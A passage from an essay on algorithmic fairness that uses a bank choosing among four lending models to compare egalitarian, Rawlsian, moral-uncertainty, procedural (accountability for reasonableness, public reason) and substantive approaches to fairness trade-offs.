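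The −5 for a default does not affect this result, because only repayers have a claim. The ranking would be the same if a default were worth −500. If every applicant in B had a claim, the harm of default would matter a great deal, as it did under the difference principle. The fourth item on the list therefore affects the result here more than the choice of pattern does.

The patterns lead to the same judgments about the four models as long as B is behind, because all four treat A the same way. The results differ when the bank can also change how it treats A. Suppose it adopts Model 2 and then gives A the same error rates as B, so that repayers in both groups average 7.4. Egalitarians now have the equality they wanted. By the maximin standard nothing has improved, because the lowest average was already 7.4. Prioritarians will object that people in A are worse off and nobody is better off, and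 sufficientarians need to know whether 7.4 is enough.

A strict pursuit of equality can even lead to rules that prefer people with lower chances of success. Wilms and Heitz trace these frontier rules to the way benefit is measured. In their example, the decision-maker gains 1 from each success and loses 0.5 from each failure, while the person approved gains 1 or loses 1. The decision-maker therefore profits from approving anyone whose chance of success is above a third, but approval helps only people whose chance is above a half. Fairness means equal average benefit, and one group has better prospects, so the decision-maker can narrow the gap by reducing that group's benefit. Refusing one person with a 90% chance of success removes 0.8 units of benefit and reduces the decision-maker's gain by 0.85. Removing the same amount of benefit by refusing people with a 60% chance takes four refusals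 and reduces the gain by 1.6, so the decision-maker loses less by refusing the applicants most likely to succeed.

In this example, such rules are no longer on the frontier if approval counts as an equal benefit for everyone, as it does under demographic parity. They would also drop out under maximin, because rejecting strong applicants in one group does not help the other. So equality can be a worse guide with a more realistic measure of benefit, which the Rawlsian account also needs, than with a cruder one.

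Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that no theory guides their sixth step. With German credit data, most of the rules on their frontier would lose the bank money. They suggest that the stakeholders might favour a few of the profitable rules, where a further small gain for the bank would mean a large loss of fairness. That is a sensible way to read a graph, but the bank still has to say what counts as a large loss.

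### One criterion for procedures

Hinsch (2026) argues in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* that a scoring procedure does not discriminate if its predictive values are equal across groups, or differ only within a tolerable range. He denies that there are several valid measures to choose from. In his view, other complaints about the results may be justified, but they are matters of distributive justice.

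He argues, in part, that a bank estimating the risk of error for a particular applicant should use everything it knows, including the model's prediction, and that this leads to predictive values. True and false positive rates describe people whose outcome is already known, and if the bank knew who would repay, it would not need a prediction. He also argues that unequal error rates are ambiguous, since they may come from a biased model or merely from different base rates, and that one has to look at the predictive values to find out which. He adds that if both kinds of measure counted as valid, companies could choose whichever suited them.

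An applicant may know that she will repay, and her risk of refusal is then the chance that the model refuses someone who will repay. Hinsch considers a similar case, an airline passenger who knows that he is not carrying a bomb, and replies that security staff cannot be obliged to act on what only the passenger knows. That is true of the decision about the passenger, but it does not follow that a later review of the procedure should ignore what has been learned since. Loi and colleagues have such a review in mind when they say that fairness can usually be tested only in retrospect.

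Under the bank's Model 1, 31% of the people refused in B would have repaid, against 33% in A, so by this measure a refusal is about as reliable in one group as in the other. But the bank refuses 40% of the repayers in B and only 10% of those in A. Of the bank's models, Model 1 comes closest to meeting Hinsch's criterion. A model that met it exactly, with A's decisions unchanged, would approve only about 271 people in B and refuse nearly half of the repayers there.

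Hinsch would not call that outcome just without further argument. He thinks distributive justice also requires that the burdens on individuals be proportionate, including the heavier burdens that fall on disadvantaged people, and that the overall distribution in society be just. But the grader who gave nearly every Muslim an A and nearly every Buddhist a B passes his test for discrimination perfectly. Hinsch also requires reasonable accuracy, so he could say that a grader who is wrong a third of the time is too inaccurate to be fair to anyone. That seems to miss what the Buddhist students would complain about.

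Hinsch's separation of the two kinds of complaint is still helpful, because it means the bank cannot treat a sound prediction as a complete defence. It helps less with the choice, because Hinsch thinks philosophy cannot determine how heavy a burden is too heavy, and leaves that to common sense and a fair political process.

### Weighing several theories

If no single principle commands agreement, the bank might draw on several. Lee, Floridi and Singh (2021), in *Formalising Trade-Offs Beyond Algorithmic Fairness*, take lessons from ethics and welfare economics and propose six steps:

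1. Define success in ethical terms, including the harm that each kind of mistake does.
2. Identify the inequalities behind differences in outcomes.
3. Identify the biases in the data and the model.
4. Choose a way to mitigate them, and revise the definition of success if necessary.
5. Turn the aims into measures, build several models and calculate the trade-offs.
6. Select the model that best reflects the decision-maker's values and priorities.

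In the early steps, the bank would have to ask why B's repayment rate is lower, which it would not have to do if it used only a frontier drawn on accuracy and approval rates. By the fifth step, however, the bank has a table of four models, and the sixth step is to consult its own values. Buijsman criticizes methods that combine theories for this vagueness.

Loi and Christen (2021), in *Choosing how to discriminate*, discuss insurance, where indirect discrimination can persist despite a ban on direct discrimination. After a European court ruling in 2011, British car insurers could no longer use a customer's sex to set prices, but men still paid more on average, partly because insurers charge extra for features more common among men's cars. An algorithm that removed such differences would predict claims less accurately.

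Loi and Christen treat uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts. The insurer assigns each moral principle a probability of being true and scores each algorithm by how strongly the principle supports or counts against it. The insurer then multiplies each score by the principle's probability and adds the results for each algorithm. In their invented example, A1 is the most accurate algorithm and discriminates most, A2 does not discriminate but is very inaccurate, and A3 lies between them. Three of the principles give reasons against discrimination, and three evaluate consequences.

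| Principle | Probability | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 0.5 | −100 | 0 | −50 |
| Other people's choice | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unjust statistical facts | 0.7 | −100 | 0 | −50 |
| Utilitarianism | 0.3 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Prioritarianism | 0.5 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.2 | −30 | 0 | −10 |
| Weighted total | | −81 | 0 | 7 |

The probabilities add up to 2.5, which need not be a mistake, because the reasons against discrimination can all be true together. The three views about consequences are rivals, and their probabilities add up to 1.

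A3 wins by a small margin. If the insurer thought it 85% likely, rather than 70%, that statistics with an unjust origin are objectionable, A3's total would fall to −0.5 and A2 would win. A2 scores zero throughout because it is too inaccurate to survive in a free market, so it has the same consequences as having no such insurance. A modest change in the insurer's confidence in one principle would therefore lead it to close the business instead of choosing a compromise.

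The lending models behave similarly. Suppose the bank is undecided between two principles, one requiring the greatest welfare for B and the other requiring equal chances for people who would repay, and that a default does twice as much harm as a repaid loan does good. The welfare scores below are B's welfare totals divided by two. The equal-chances scores run from 100, for no gap in true positive rates, to 0, for the widest gap, which is Model 1's.

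| | Welfare | Equal chances | Total if welfare principle is 90% likely | 50% likely | 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 50 | 20 |
| Model 2 | 90 | 53 | 86 | 72 | 61 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 80 |
| Model 4 | −40 | 80 | −28 | 20 | 56 |

Model 1 ranks highest if the bank's confidence in the welfare principle is above 84%, Model 3 if that confidence is below 34%, and Model 2 if it is in between.

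### Whether the numbers have a basis

Buijsman objects that there is no principled way to set the scores or the probabilities. The scores may be the weaker part, because they have to be comparable across theories, so someone must decide how many points of welfare equal one point of equal chances. If the bank decided that unequal chances, supposing they are wrong at all, are twice as wrong as the table assumes, Model 3 would beat Model 2 by 100 to 98 at 50% confidence. Loi and Christen suggest asking experts for scores within a fixed interval, but a utilitarian's 50 may not mean the same as an egalitarian's 50, even if both use an interval of −100 to 100. Loi and Christen call the proposal modest, say that it is not ready for use, and warn readers not to assume that its numbers are precise.

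A defender can reply that committing to one theory only conceals the uncertainty. A bank that applies only Rawls's theory chooses as though that theory were 100% likely to be true. That probability also lacks a principled basis, and it is less believable. Hertweck and colleagues make the same point about values in general, arguing that a bank makes value choices even if it does not state them.

This reply succeeds against anyone who claims that a single theory avoids arbitrary weights, but it does less to support any particular weights. The bank can reduce the problem by checking how much its answer depends on them. On the scores in the table, Model 2 wins whether the bank's confidence in the welfare principle is 40% or 80%. If the scores for equal chances are doubled, Model 2 wins when that confidence is between 51% and 91%, so a bank that is about 70% confident could choose Model 2 on either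 set of scores.

Weighing theories can also favour a model that no single theory would. Neither principle ranks Model 2 first, so a bank committed to one of them would never adopt it. A bank that weighs both could tell a refused applicant that it was unsure which of two claims was stronger and chose a model that avoids the worst violation of either. This gives the applicant a reason they can understand. It is weaker than the reason a convinced Rawlsian could give, but it is honest if the bank is unsure.

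### Looking for consensus

Loi and Christen's other method, which does not require probabilities, uses Rawls's later idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral views support the same rule for their own reasons. Under this method, an insurer should replace its most accurate algorithm with a less discriminatory one if and only if the new algorithm produces more total welfare, improves the position of the worst off, reduces social inequality and can survive in a free market. Utilitarians, prioritarians and egalitarians then all have reason to prefer the new algorithm, even if none of them thinks it is the best available.

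Suppose the bank now uses Model 1 and can afford any of the others. Group A is treated the same under every model and Group B is behind, so any change that raises B's welfare passes all of the first three tests. If a default does as much harm as a repaid loan does good, only Model 2 passes. If it does half as much harm, Models 2, 3 and 4 all pass, and the rule does not determine which to use. If it does twice as much, none passes.

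In that last case, Loi and Christen say, the method does not justify abandoning the accurate model. The existing model therefore stays in place whenever the theories disagree, although nobody has had to defend it by the same standard. On the same facts, a bank that started with Model 2 would keep it if the proposed replacement were Model 3, and would have to move to Model 1 only if Model 1 passed every test.

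The consensus is also narrower than it sounds, because Loi and Christen assume that all the clients object to indirect discrimination and that each judges consequences by one of three theories. This excludes anyone who thinks that creditworthy people deserve equal chances whatever the effect on welfare. Such a person could reject the move from Model 1 to Model 2 as too small, and the rule includes no argument against that objection.

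## The view that a fair public process should decide

A consensus rule like Loi and Christen's works only when rival theories support the same change of model, which they often do not. But people who disagree about justice might still agree on how to choose a model or which reasons may count. The bank could then justify Model 2 to someone who prefers Model 3 by showing that it used a procedure and reasons that both can accept.

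### Accountability for reasonableness

The best-known process of this kind comes from healthcare. No country can pay for every treatment its citizens could reasonably claim, and people disagree about whose claims should come first. Norman Daniels and James Sabin thought that no agreed principle was detailed enough to settle such disputes. They asked instead when a patient has sufficient reason to accept a health plan's refusal as legitimate and fair. Their answer, known as accountability for reasonableness, has become one of the most important standards in the field, according to Heinrichs (2023), in *Hammer or Measuring Tape?*. It sets four conditions:

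- Publicity: anyone can find out what the organisation decided and why.
- Relevance: the organisation relies on evidence, reasons and principles that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, if they wanted terms of cooperation they could justify to one another.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the organisation can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
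- Regulation: the organisation itself or a public body enforces the other three conditions.

In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong applies these conditions to the choice of a fairness measure. He argues that this choice is political because each measure favours some people's interests. A judge using COMPAS wants a high-risk label to be reliable, while a defendant wants to avoid being labelled high-risk by mistake. No technical improvement can settle whose interest should come first, and in a democracy people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them.

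Wong makes the conditions stricter in places. A company must explain in plain language what its algorithm does to each group, and its use of the algorithm is illegitimate if it cannot. He also wants public agencies to enforce the process, because private firms answer mainly to their shareholders. Under his proposal, the bank would publish something like the table of four models, give its reasons for favouring one, hear from applicants in both groups, and reopen the decision if defaults turned out to be more harmful than it had expected.

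Accountability for reasonableness does not select a model, but it makes the bank's choice illegitimate unless the bank can defend it. A set of weights selects a model even if no one can defend the weights. Wong draws a similar contrast with a study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, who asked crowdsourced participants which information an algorithm could fairly use and designed the algorithm to match their votes. He objects that this only adds up preferences. If 60% of applicants voted for Model 3, the other 40% would learn that they had lost, but not the majority's reasons. People who exchange reasons have to answer one another, and they may learn from those the algorithm harms.

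A panel may still need to vote after exchanging reasons, so the contrast is between voting after trying to justify a decision and voting instead of trying to justify one.

Daniels and Sabin also have a different aim from Buijsman, who wants to know why one model is best. They want to explain why people who disagree with a decision should accept it. An applicant in B might agree that the bank was entitled to choose Model 1 after a proper hearing, yet still think Model 2 fairer. Any reasons the hearing produces for thinking Model 1 best come from the people taking part, not from the four conditions.

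### Effects that the reasons do not mention

Heinrichs argues that research on algorithmic fairness has exposed a weakness in the relevance condition. The condition applies to the reasons a procedure uses, but a procedure can treat groups very differently without using any objectionable reason.

One of his examples is an American policy for allocating donor kidneys, which aimed to gain as many years of healthy life as possible from each organ. The policy did not consider ethnicity, but people of colour received transplants at a lower rate because transplants last longer when the tissue of donor and recipient matches, most donors were white, and tissue types differ between populations. A revised policy gave less weight to matching, which reduced the disparity but also somewhat reduced the years of healthy life gained.

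Another example is an algorithm that assigned American patients to a programme of extra care by predicting their future needs from the past cost of their care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same past costs, people of colour were in significantly worse health. When the researchers used patients' health instead of past costs, significantly more people of colour qualified.

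Heinrichs concludes that the relevance condition should include a duty to measure how a proposed criterion affects different groups. Algorithms can help measure this, which is why his title compares them to a measuring tape. For instance, researchers can estimate what a refused applicant would have to do to reverse the refusal, and whether this would be harder for one group than for another. That would show how useful the right to challenge a decision is in practice.

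Daniels and Sabin could reply that fair-minded people would consider a disparity relevant evidence, and that their revision condition already allows a decision to be reopened when new evidence appears. This is true, but neither condition requires anyone to look for the evidence, as the amendment would. A bank could publish its reasons for Model 1 in good faith without knowing that the model rejects 40% of the repayers in B, since it never sees those people repay.

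Heinrichs accepts that measurement cannot determine whether a disparity is unjust. He also warns that decisions about what to measure may have left out the people concerned.

### Reasons that all reasonable people can accept

Even if the bank has measured the effects and published its reasons, a refused applicant may reject them. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) discusses a customer who asks a bank to justify an automated refusal. The bank could cite its model's past success, the science behind a psychometric test or, in a more fanciful case, divine providence, and the customer might doubt any of these. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but letting the customer's standards always prevail would allow anyone to veto even the most careful model.

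Binns's solution is public reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes this as the requirement that the rules of our common life be justifiable or acceptable to everyone over whom they are supposed to have authority. Its defenders often argue that people are free and equal, so nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's moral or political authority. Binns extends the idea from the state to those who use algorithms. The bank would have to defend its model by moral and scientific standards that all reasonable people could accept.

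The scientific standards matter because people can disagree about evidence as well as values. For example, being a woman may correlate with careful driving without causing it, and some people think only a causal link justifies a lower insurance premium.

Public reason constrains applicants too. If landlords used to favour members of one religion and a new scoring system does not, those members cannot complain about losing their advantage, because not everyone could accept their religion as a reason to prefer them.

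Binns considers the objection that democratic laws already supply these constraints. He replies that legislators cannot foresee how every system will develop, and that having to state a system's goals and limits can reveal legal problems. He also suggests that if a model is too complex to explain, and the bank can say only that a neural network produced the refusal, we may decide that the bank's justification fails by default.

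In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk is less hopeful about explanations meant to empower individuals. Governments can publish how a system works or tell people what would have changed their result, but Pamuk argues that both approaches create problematic dependence among the public, officials and AI experts. Pamuk therefore proposes explanations that make public scrutiny easier.

Binns deliberately leaves open which principles reasonable people share. His examples are equal basic liberty, equality of opportunity and a just distribution of income and wealth. Almost everyone favours a just distribution, but a Rawlsian and a libertarian mean different things by it, and the choice between the four models may depend on that disagreement.

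### The Reasonable Endorsement Test

*What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, a chapter of Rubel, Castro and Pham's book *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), offers a more specific test. Under this test, an action is wrong unless it complies with principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse. People can endorse a principle because it fits their own values or because it sets fair terms of cooperation. The test concerns what people could endorse, not what they have agreed to, so it does not require an actual hearing.

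Their main case is IMPACT, a system that Washington, DC introduced to identify ineffective teachers. The city fired roughly the bottom 2% of teachers in 2010 and the bottom 5% in 2011. A large part of each score came from a statistical model that tried to isolate the teacher's contribution to pupils' test results. Rubel and colleagues assess the system by four factors:

- Reliability: the American Statistical Association warns that such models produce unstable rankings, and that teachers account for only about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores. One teacher did so well in classroom observations that her evaluators wanted to film her as an example, but the model pulled her overall score down to average.
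- Responsibility: poverty affects how well pupils learn, and teachers cannot control it. In the city's poorest ward, 88% of pupils came from low-income families.
- Stakes: a low score could end a career. Teachers might accept the same scores if they received them privately, as advice.
- Relative burden: the system plausibly did most harm to teachers in poor areas, where teachers from minorities tend to work.

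Rubel and colleagues conclude that teachers could not reasonably endorse IMPACT. Their argument is persuasive because all four factors count against the system, and the city could have stopped firing people over its scores.

Lending is harder because the complaints conflict. Under Model 1, repayers in B can object that the bank refuses 40% of them, compared with 10% in A. Under Model 4, defaulters in B can object that it gives harmful loans to 56% of them, compared with 20% in A. Rubel and colleagues recognise that a complaint may be unreasonable if every alternative would burden others at least as much. The bank therefore has to compare the burdens, but the four factors do not determine how much each one counts.

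Rubel and colleagues do not count fairness among the factors because they regard it as the conclusion. A system is fair if everyone could reasonably endorse it, so using fairness as a premise would be circular. But relative burden, which they do count, brings back part of the dispute about fairness. They imagine a version of COMPAS that wrongly labels Black defendants high-risk twice as often as white defendants, because the police stop and search Black citizens more. In a second version, the police do not discriminate, and the tool mislabels everyone at the rate Black defendants faced in the first. The second version is worse for white defendants and no better for Black defendants, yet only the first seems clearly objectionable to Rubel and colleagues, who attribute this to the uneven burden. However, the police also behave differently in the two versions, so the comparison does not show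 that an uneven burden is wrong in itself. Many egalitarians would say that it is, but other reasonable people might not.

### Rawlsian reasons for people who reject Rawls

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* argues that this kind of disagreement undermines most public accusations of algorithmic bias. When we call an algorithm biased in a law, an official guideline or a protest, we are demanding that somebody change it. According to the paper, we may make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree that the change is morally required. Otherwise we are imposing our will on our moral equals. On its account, a disagreement is reasonable only if both sides are adequately motivated by morality, have equally good evidence, and still disagree after reasoning flawlessly.

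The paper's main example is an algorithm that detects serious eye disease in people with diabetes. Trained staff detect 90% of cases, while the algorithm detects 97% in an ethnic group M and 100% in everyone else. Egalitarians object to the new gap. Prioritarians may accept it because M gains too, though they may still want the developers to do more for M. Sufficientarians can say that 97% is enough. Since there is nothing wrong with the gap under at least one reasonable theory, the paper concludes that we should not publicly call the algorithm biased.

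The verdict changes if the algorithm detects only 89% of cases in M, which is below the standard of care doctors already provide. Sufficientarians now object. Libertarians also object, because a doctor who uses the algorithm on these patients deceives them about the care they can expect. In general, the most permissive reasonable theory sets the standard.

The paper also disputes the assumption, common in accounts of bias, that anyone who adds to an unjust inequality acts wrongly. In its example, prejudices about race and looks may have helped the singer Taylor Swift succeed, and her ticket sales may widen unjust inequalities, but it is hard to believe that she is wrong to sell tickets. So even if a bank's model widens a racial wealth gap that began with discrimination in schools and housing, people can reasonably disagree about whether the bank does wrong by using it.

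If this argument is sound, it limits what a Rawlsian may demand. A regulator could not order every bank to adopt the model that is best for the worst-off just because the difference principle requires it, since libertarians and sufficientarians reject that principle. The same would apply to the legislator who wanted to write Rawls's principles into contract law.

A bank that applies Rawls's difference principle to its own model has power over its applicants, and an applicant who rejects the principle can still ask why the bank refused her. The paper seems to permit the bank's choice, since it allows a chief executive to decide that her company's algorithm is too biased to use. But there it considers only whether the executive is imposing her will on others by refusing to use the algorithm.

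The bank can sometimes answer an applicant without mentioning Rawls. If a default does twice as much harm as a repaid loan does good, the extra loans made in B under Model 2 would on average leave the borrowers worse off. An applicant can understand that reason without accepting any theory of justice. A libertarian applicant might reply that she is entitled to take that risk. If the loans would lose the bank money, it could then tell her so and say that it has no duty to make them. She can accept that reason even though a Rawlsian might not think it sufficient.

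This approach fails when the theories favour different models. If a default does only as much harm as a repaid loan does good, the difference principle selects Model 2, even if Model 1 earns more. A libertarian shareholder may then ask for a reason, and a purely Rawlsian reason will not persuade him.

The argument against Rawlsian demands has two weak points. First, the paper does not establish that people who reasoned flawlessly would still disagree about Rawls, and it acknowledges that each theory must be shown to be reasonable. A Rawlsian may think that libertarians have made a mistake. Second, under the rule that the most permissive theory wins, only society's demands on the bank count. An applicant has to live with the bank's decision, so reducing those demands may leave her with a greater burden.

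### What a process cannot settle

A process may fail to settle the trade-off even when everyone agrees about which reasons are relevant. Heinrichs reports Alex Friedman's objection that people can disagree as stubbornly about how much reasons weigh as about which ones to include. The members of a lending panel might all agree that defaults and refusals both hurt people in B, and still disagree about which matters more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* lists indeterminacy among the standard objections to the whole approach.

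Defenders can reply that public reason is meant to give people shared terms for their disagreement, not to end it. The panel could reject models supported only by bad reasons, such as the convenience of the bank's software supplier, and then vote on the rest. This is a good reply if every remaining model is acceptable, but a vote would not make a seriously unjust model just.

Daniels and Sabin hold that where people share no prior standard, a fair process determines what counts as a fair outcome. But their revision condition is hard to reconcile with this view. Wong supports the condition partly because mistakes would do too much harm if nobody could correct them. If fairness were whatever the process produced, the only possible mistakes would be failures to follow the process. The kidney policy had a different kind of fault. Its reasons looked acceptable, but its effects were the problem.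 Correcting such faults requires an idea of a fair outcome that does not come from the process.

The outcome also depends on who takes part. Kiva, a non-profit, lets individuals lend small sums to borrowers around the world, and its recommendation algorithm affects which borrowers they see. In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held workshops with nine Kiva employees to discuss trade-offs and identify measures of justice that the organisation could monitor. They chose employees because they will decide what Kiva does next, and because staff in different departments know the concerns of borrowers, lenders and local partners. This is a sensible way to design measures, but no borrowers took part, so the workshops could not test whether borrowers would accept the reasons for Kiva's choices.

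Any process of this kind also needs a standard for which reasons count. Critics complain that Daniels and Sabin never properly define "fair-minded" people. Friedman adds that people disagree about which disagreements are reasonable. For example, some think it unreasonable to question the sanctity of life, while others object to expecting everyone to accept it as a reason.

Wong favours Gabriele Badano's stricter condition, which requires decision-makers to look for reasons that every reasonable person could accept. Since every choice has losers, they should choose the option most acceptable to the people who find it least acceptable. Overall efficiency cannot override the claims of the most vulnerable. Wong admits that this does not settle how to compare competing claims, so the bank must add its own method.

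One way to measure a person's complaint is to multiply their chance of being harmed by the size of the harm. Let 1 be the benefit a repayer loses when the bank refuses them a loan, and let h be the harm of a default, as before. Group A fares the same under every model, so only complaints from B can affect the choice. The table gives the larger of the complaints from B's repayers and B's defaulters.

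| | Repayers refused | Defaulters approved | Largest complaint if h = 0.5 | If h = 1 | If h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Model 2 | 24% | 20% | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Model 3 | 10% | 45% | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Model 4 | 4% | 56% | 0.28 | 0.56 | 1.12 |

The model to choose is the one with the smallest figure in each column: Model 3 if h is 0.5, Model 2 if h is 1, and either Model 1 or Model 2 if h is 2. The difference principle, applied to B's total welfare, selected Models 4, 2 and 1. The results differ because a total allows small gains to many people to outweigh a large loss to a few, which Badano's condition is meant to prevent.

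The stricter condition therefore makes the process more informative, but only by assuming a view about whose complaints matter most, which a utilitarian could reasonably reject. So the bank cannot avoid the dispute between theories of justice by adopting this version. The original relevance condition would let the bank avoid taking sides, but it would give less help with the choice.

North claims that his account of guidance is incompatible with procedural theories of politics. His referendum example, in which Amy uses a principle of justice to work out how to vote, suggests why. If justice were whatever the referendum decided, she could not do this, because there would be no answer until the votes were counted. Members of a lending panel would have the same problem.

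The problem does not arise if the process decides only which model the bank may legitimately use, and the panel's members remain free to argue about which model is fairest. A Rawlsian member could then argue for the model that is best for B, and would need an estimate of h to make her case. A libertarian member could argue against her and still accept the panel's decision as legitimate if he lost.

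## The view that choosing between models is the wrong question

A lending panel that debates the four models takes for granted that half the applicants in B would default, that a default does a fixed amount of harm, and that the bank can only approve or refuse. Some critics of algorithmic fairness think the injustice lies mostly in facts like these. On their view, a theory that picks the right model for the bank still guides the wrong act.

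### Formal and substantive fairness

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls the usual approach "formal algorithmic fairness". Researchers who take this approach look at a single decision point, such as when a bank approves or refuses someone, and check whether the algorithm treats people properly. When they find that fairness measures conflict, they either defend one measure or calculate the trade-offs between several. Green objects that both responses leave out how the groups came to differ and what happens to people after an unfavourable decision.

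Green's main example is a court that jails defendants before trial if an algorithm rates them as likely to reoffend. An algorithm that never made a mistake would satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity. But Black defendants in the United States reoffend at higher rates, which Green attributes to past and present discrimination, so the court would still jail a larger share of them. Similarly, a perfect lending model approves 80% of A and 50% of B. If discrimination in schools and jobs produced that gap, removing every error from the model would not remove the injustice.

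Green's alternative is "substantive algorithmic fairness", but he doesn't use "substantive" as Buijsman does. For Buijsman, a substantive theory is an account of what fairness or justice consists in. Green takes the word from legal and philosophical work on substantive equality, which aims to end social hierarchies in which dominant groups treat others as inferior. The difference principle is substantive in Buijsman's sense, but a bank that uses it only to rank four models is still practising formal fairness in Green's sense, because the bank considers nothing beyond one decision.

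Green's method has three steps. The first is to ask whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, he has the developer return to the formal measures. Otherwise, the second step is to look for reforms. A "relational" reform reduces the disparity before anyone makes a decision, for instance by widening access to education and housing. A "structural" reform reduces the harm that follows an unfavourable decision. For instance, a court could detain fewer people whatever their risk, or respond to high risk with practical help. Green leaves the question of whether an algorithm would be useful until the third step. Several American states, for example, use algorithms to clear criminal records faster.

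He describes this as an escape from the conflict between fairness measures, but it is only a partial one. If reforms raised B's repayment rate from 50% to 65%, the gap in approval rates would fall from 21 points to 10.5 for a model with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20% in both groups. The conflict shrinks as the groups' repayment rates get closer, but it disappears only when they are equal. Structural reforms don't remove the conflict, though they make it matter less.

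### Judging a system by what it does

Green develops the approach in *Algorithmic Realism*, a handbook for data scientists published in October 2026. Its central premise is that the ultimate test of an algorithm is its impact in practice (Green 2026, *Ben Green on Algorithmic Realism*). The book sets out a workflow from choosing a problem to retiring the algorithm.

The idea grew out of projects that went wrong for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Green told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, about a model he helped build to show Memphis which properties needed investment. The city had no money to renovate or demolish them, and the web platform soon stopped working because nobody there could maintain it. Green also worked on an algorithm for preventing gun violence, then saw police departments use similar systems to arrest people at risk instead of supporting them.

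A study of Kentucky courts is better evidence because it measured what happened. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, reports Megan Stevenson's finding that release rates rose more for white defendants than for Black defendants when the state introduced risk scores. Within any one county the increases were similar, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed cities did. Comparing the algorithm's error rates could not have revealed this disparity.

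### Fairness as something to optimize

Another criticism is mathematical. Developers often train a model to maximise performance minus a penalty for the gap between groups. *Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024; published in *Machine Learning* in 2025) shows that this can lead to "cherry-picking", which means selecting someone with worse prospects over someone with better prospects from the same group.

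Suppose the bank uses Model 1 and wants predictive parity. In A, 94.7% of approved applicants repay, compared with 85.7% in B. The bank could close the gap by approving another 80 people in A whom it expected to default. Then 720 of the 840 people approved in A would repay, which is also 85.7%. The bank would still refuse 80 people in A who would have repaid, and nobody in B would be better off.

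Researchers usually treat cherry-picking as a trick that someone would have to play on purpose. Favier and Calders prove that it can also result from honest optimization. For predictive parity and similar measures, there are groups and ways of scoring performance for which every optimal model cherry-picks. They leave open how often this happens, but they expect it to be fairly common because data on marginalised groups tend to be worse.

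Their result has little bearing on the bank's four models. They also prove that for demographic parity, equal true positive rates or equal false positive rates, there is always an optimal model that does not cherry-pick, which developers can find by setting a suitable cutoff for each group. Models 2, 3 and 4 each satisfy one of those measures and use a cutoff.

Their advice is to stop optimizing for fairness, build a model whose scores are well calibrated (so that 70% of the people with a score of 70% repay), and then decide on a fairness policy in a separate, open step. For the bank, that step would mean choosing cutoffs, which is again the choice between the four models. So the paper supports Buijsman's demand for reasons more than it supports Green's claim that the bank is asking the wrong question.

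### What the bank owes every applicant

Narayanan goes further than Favier and Calders, although he co-wrote *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a standard textbook on these measures. He thinks fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the organisation, its staff and the people it judges, so he considers it a category error to ask whether one component's statistics are fair.

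Narayanan also argues that researchers have concentrated on complaints that a system treats some people worse than others. Following the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, he distinguishes these from non-comparative complaints, that a system denies people something owed to anyone, regardless of how others fare. If COMPAS had made the same errors for Black and white defendants, it could still be wrong to jail people for crimes they have not committed. Reporters found that one hiring tool gave the same video interview a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf. A rejected candidate could object to that even if the tool favoured bookshelves equally in every group.

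Comparisons between groups can hide such complaints in lending too. All four models refuse 80 people in A who would repay, and the fairness measures use A's figures as the standard for B. But if the bank refused one of the 80 because of a mistake in her credit record and gave her no way to correct it, she has a complaint whatever happens in B. Narayanan counts the lack of explanations and appeals among the main reasons algorithmic harms persist. Companies resist providing either because both require staff, which reduces the savings from automation.

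Non-comparative claims can also help the bank choose a model. Suppose the bank has a duty to every applicant not to make them a loan they will probably default on. Of the 130 people in B whom Model 2 approves and Model 1 refuses, 62% would repay. Of the 195 more whom Model 3 approves, only 36% would. If the bank cannot tell which of those 195 are likely to repay, the duty rules out Models 3 and 4 without any comparison between A and B. Some applicants would object that they should be free to take that risk.

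These claims add to comparative ones without replacing them. A bank that gave everyone an explanation and a chance to appeal could still use Model 1, and repayers in B could reasonably ask why it refused them so much more often than repayers in A.

### Options beyond the four models

If discrimination explains B's lower repayment rate, and defaults set the group back further, a bank using Green's method would look for changes to make outside the model. It cannot reform schools, but it can change what happens to its borrowers. It could offer smaller loans, longer repayment periods or a pause after a job loss, which might make default less damaging. It could also contact people when they first miss a payment and agree a new schedule, which might prevent some defaults.

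The table shows B's welfare, again measured in units of one repaid loan, assuming that a default currently does twice as much harm as a repaid loan does good. The effects of the two reforms are invented.

| | Present terms | Terms that halve the harm of default | Support that prevents 30% of defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 200 | 250 | 245 |
| Model 2 | 180 | 280 | 270 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 225 | 202.5 |
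| Model 4 | −80 | 200 | 172 |

With gentler terms, even Model 4 does as much for B as the best model does now. Model 1 is best on present terms, but Model 2 is better once support prevents more than about 13% of defaults. A panel that chose Model 1 before considering support could therefore have chosen the wrong model. This is the strongest argument for the view, and it does not depend on Green's account of hierarchy, so a utilitarian or a Rawlsian could accept it too.

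The table leaves out what the reforms cost the bank. It is also hard to direct support to the people it would help. Narayanan compares a student who may drop out because she is struggling with one who plans to leave and found a company. Both are at high risk of dropping out, but counselling would help only the first. Likewise, a borrower who has fallen ill may recover with a three-month pause, while another would default even with the pause. A model that predicts default cannot distinguish them, so the bank would have to test how its support affects repayment.

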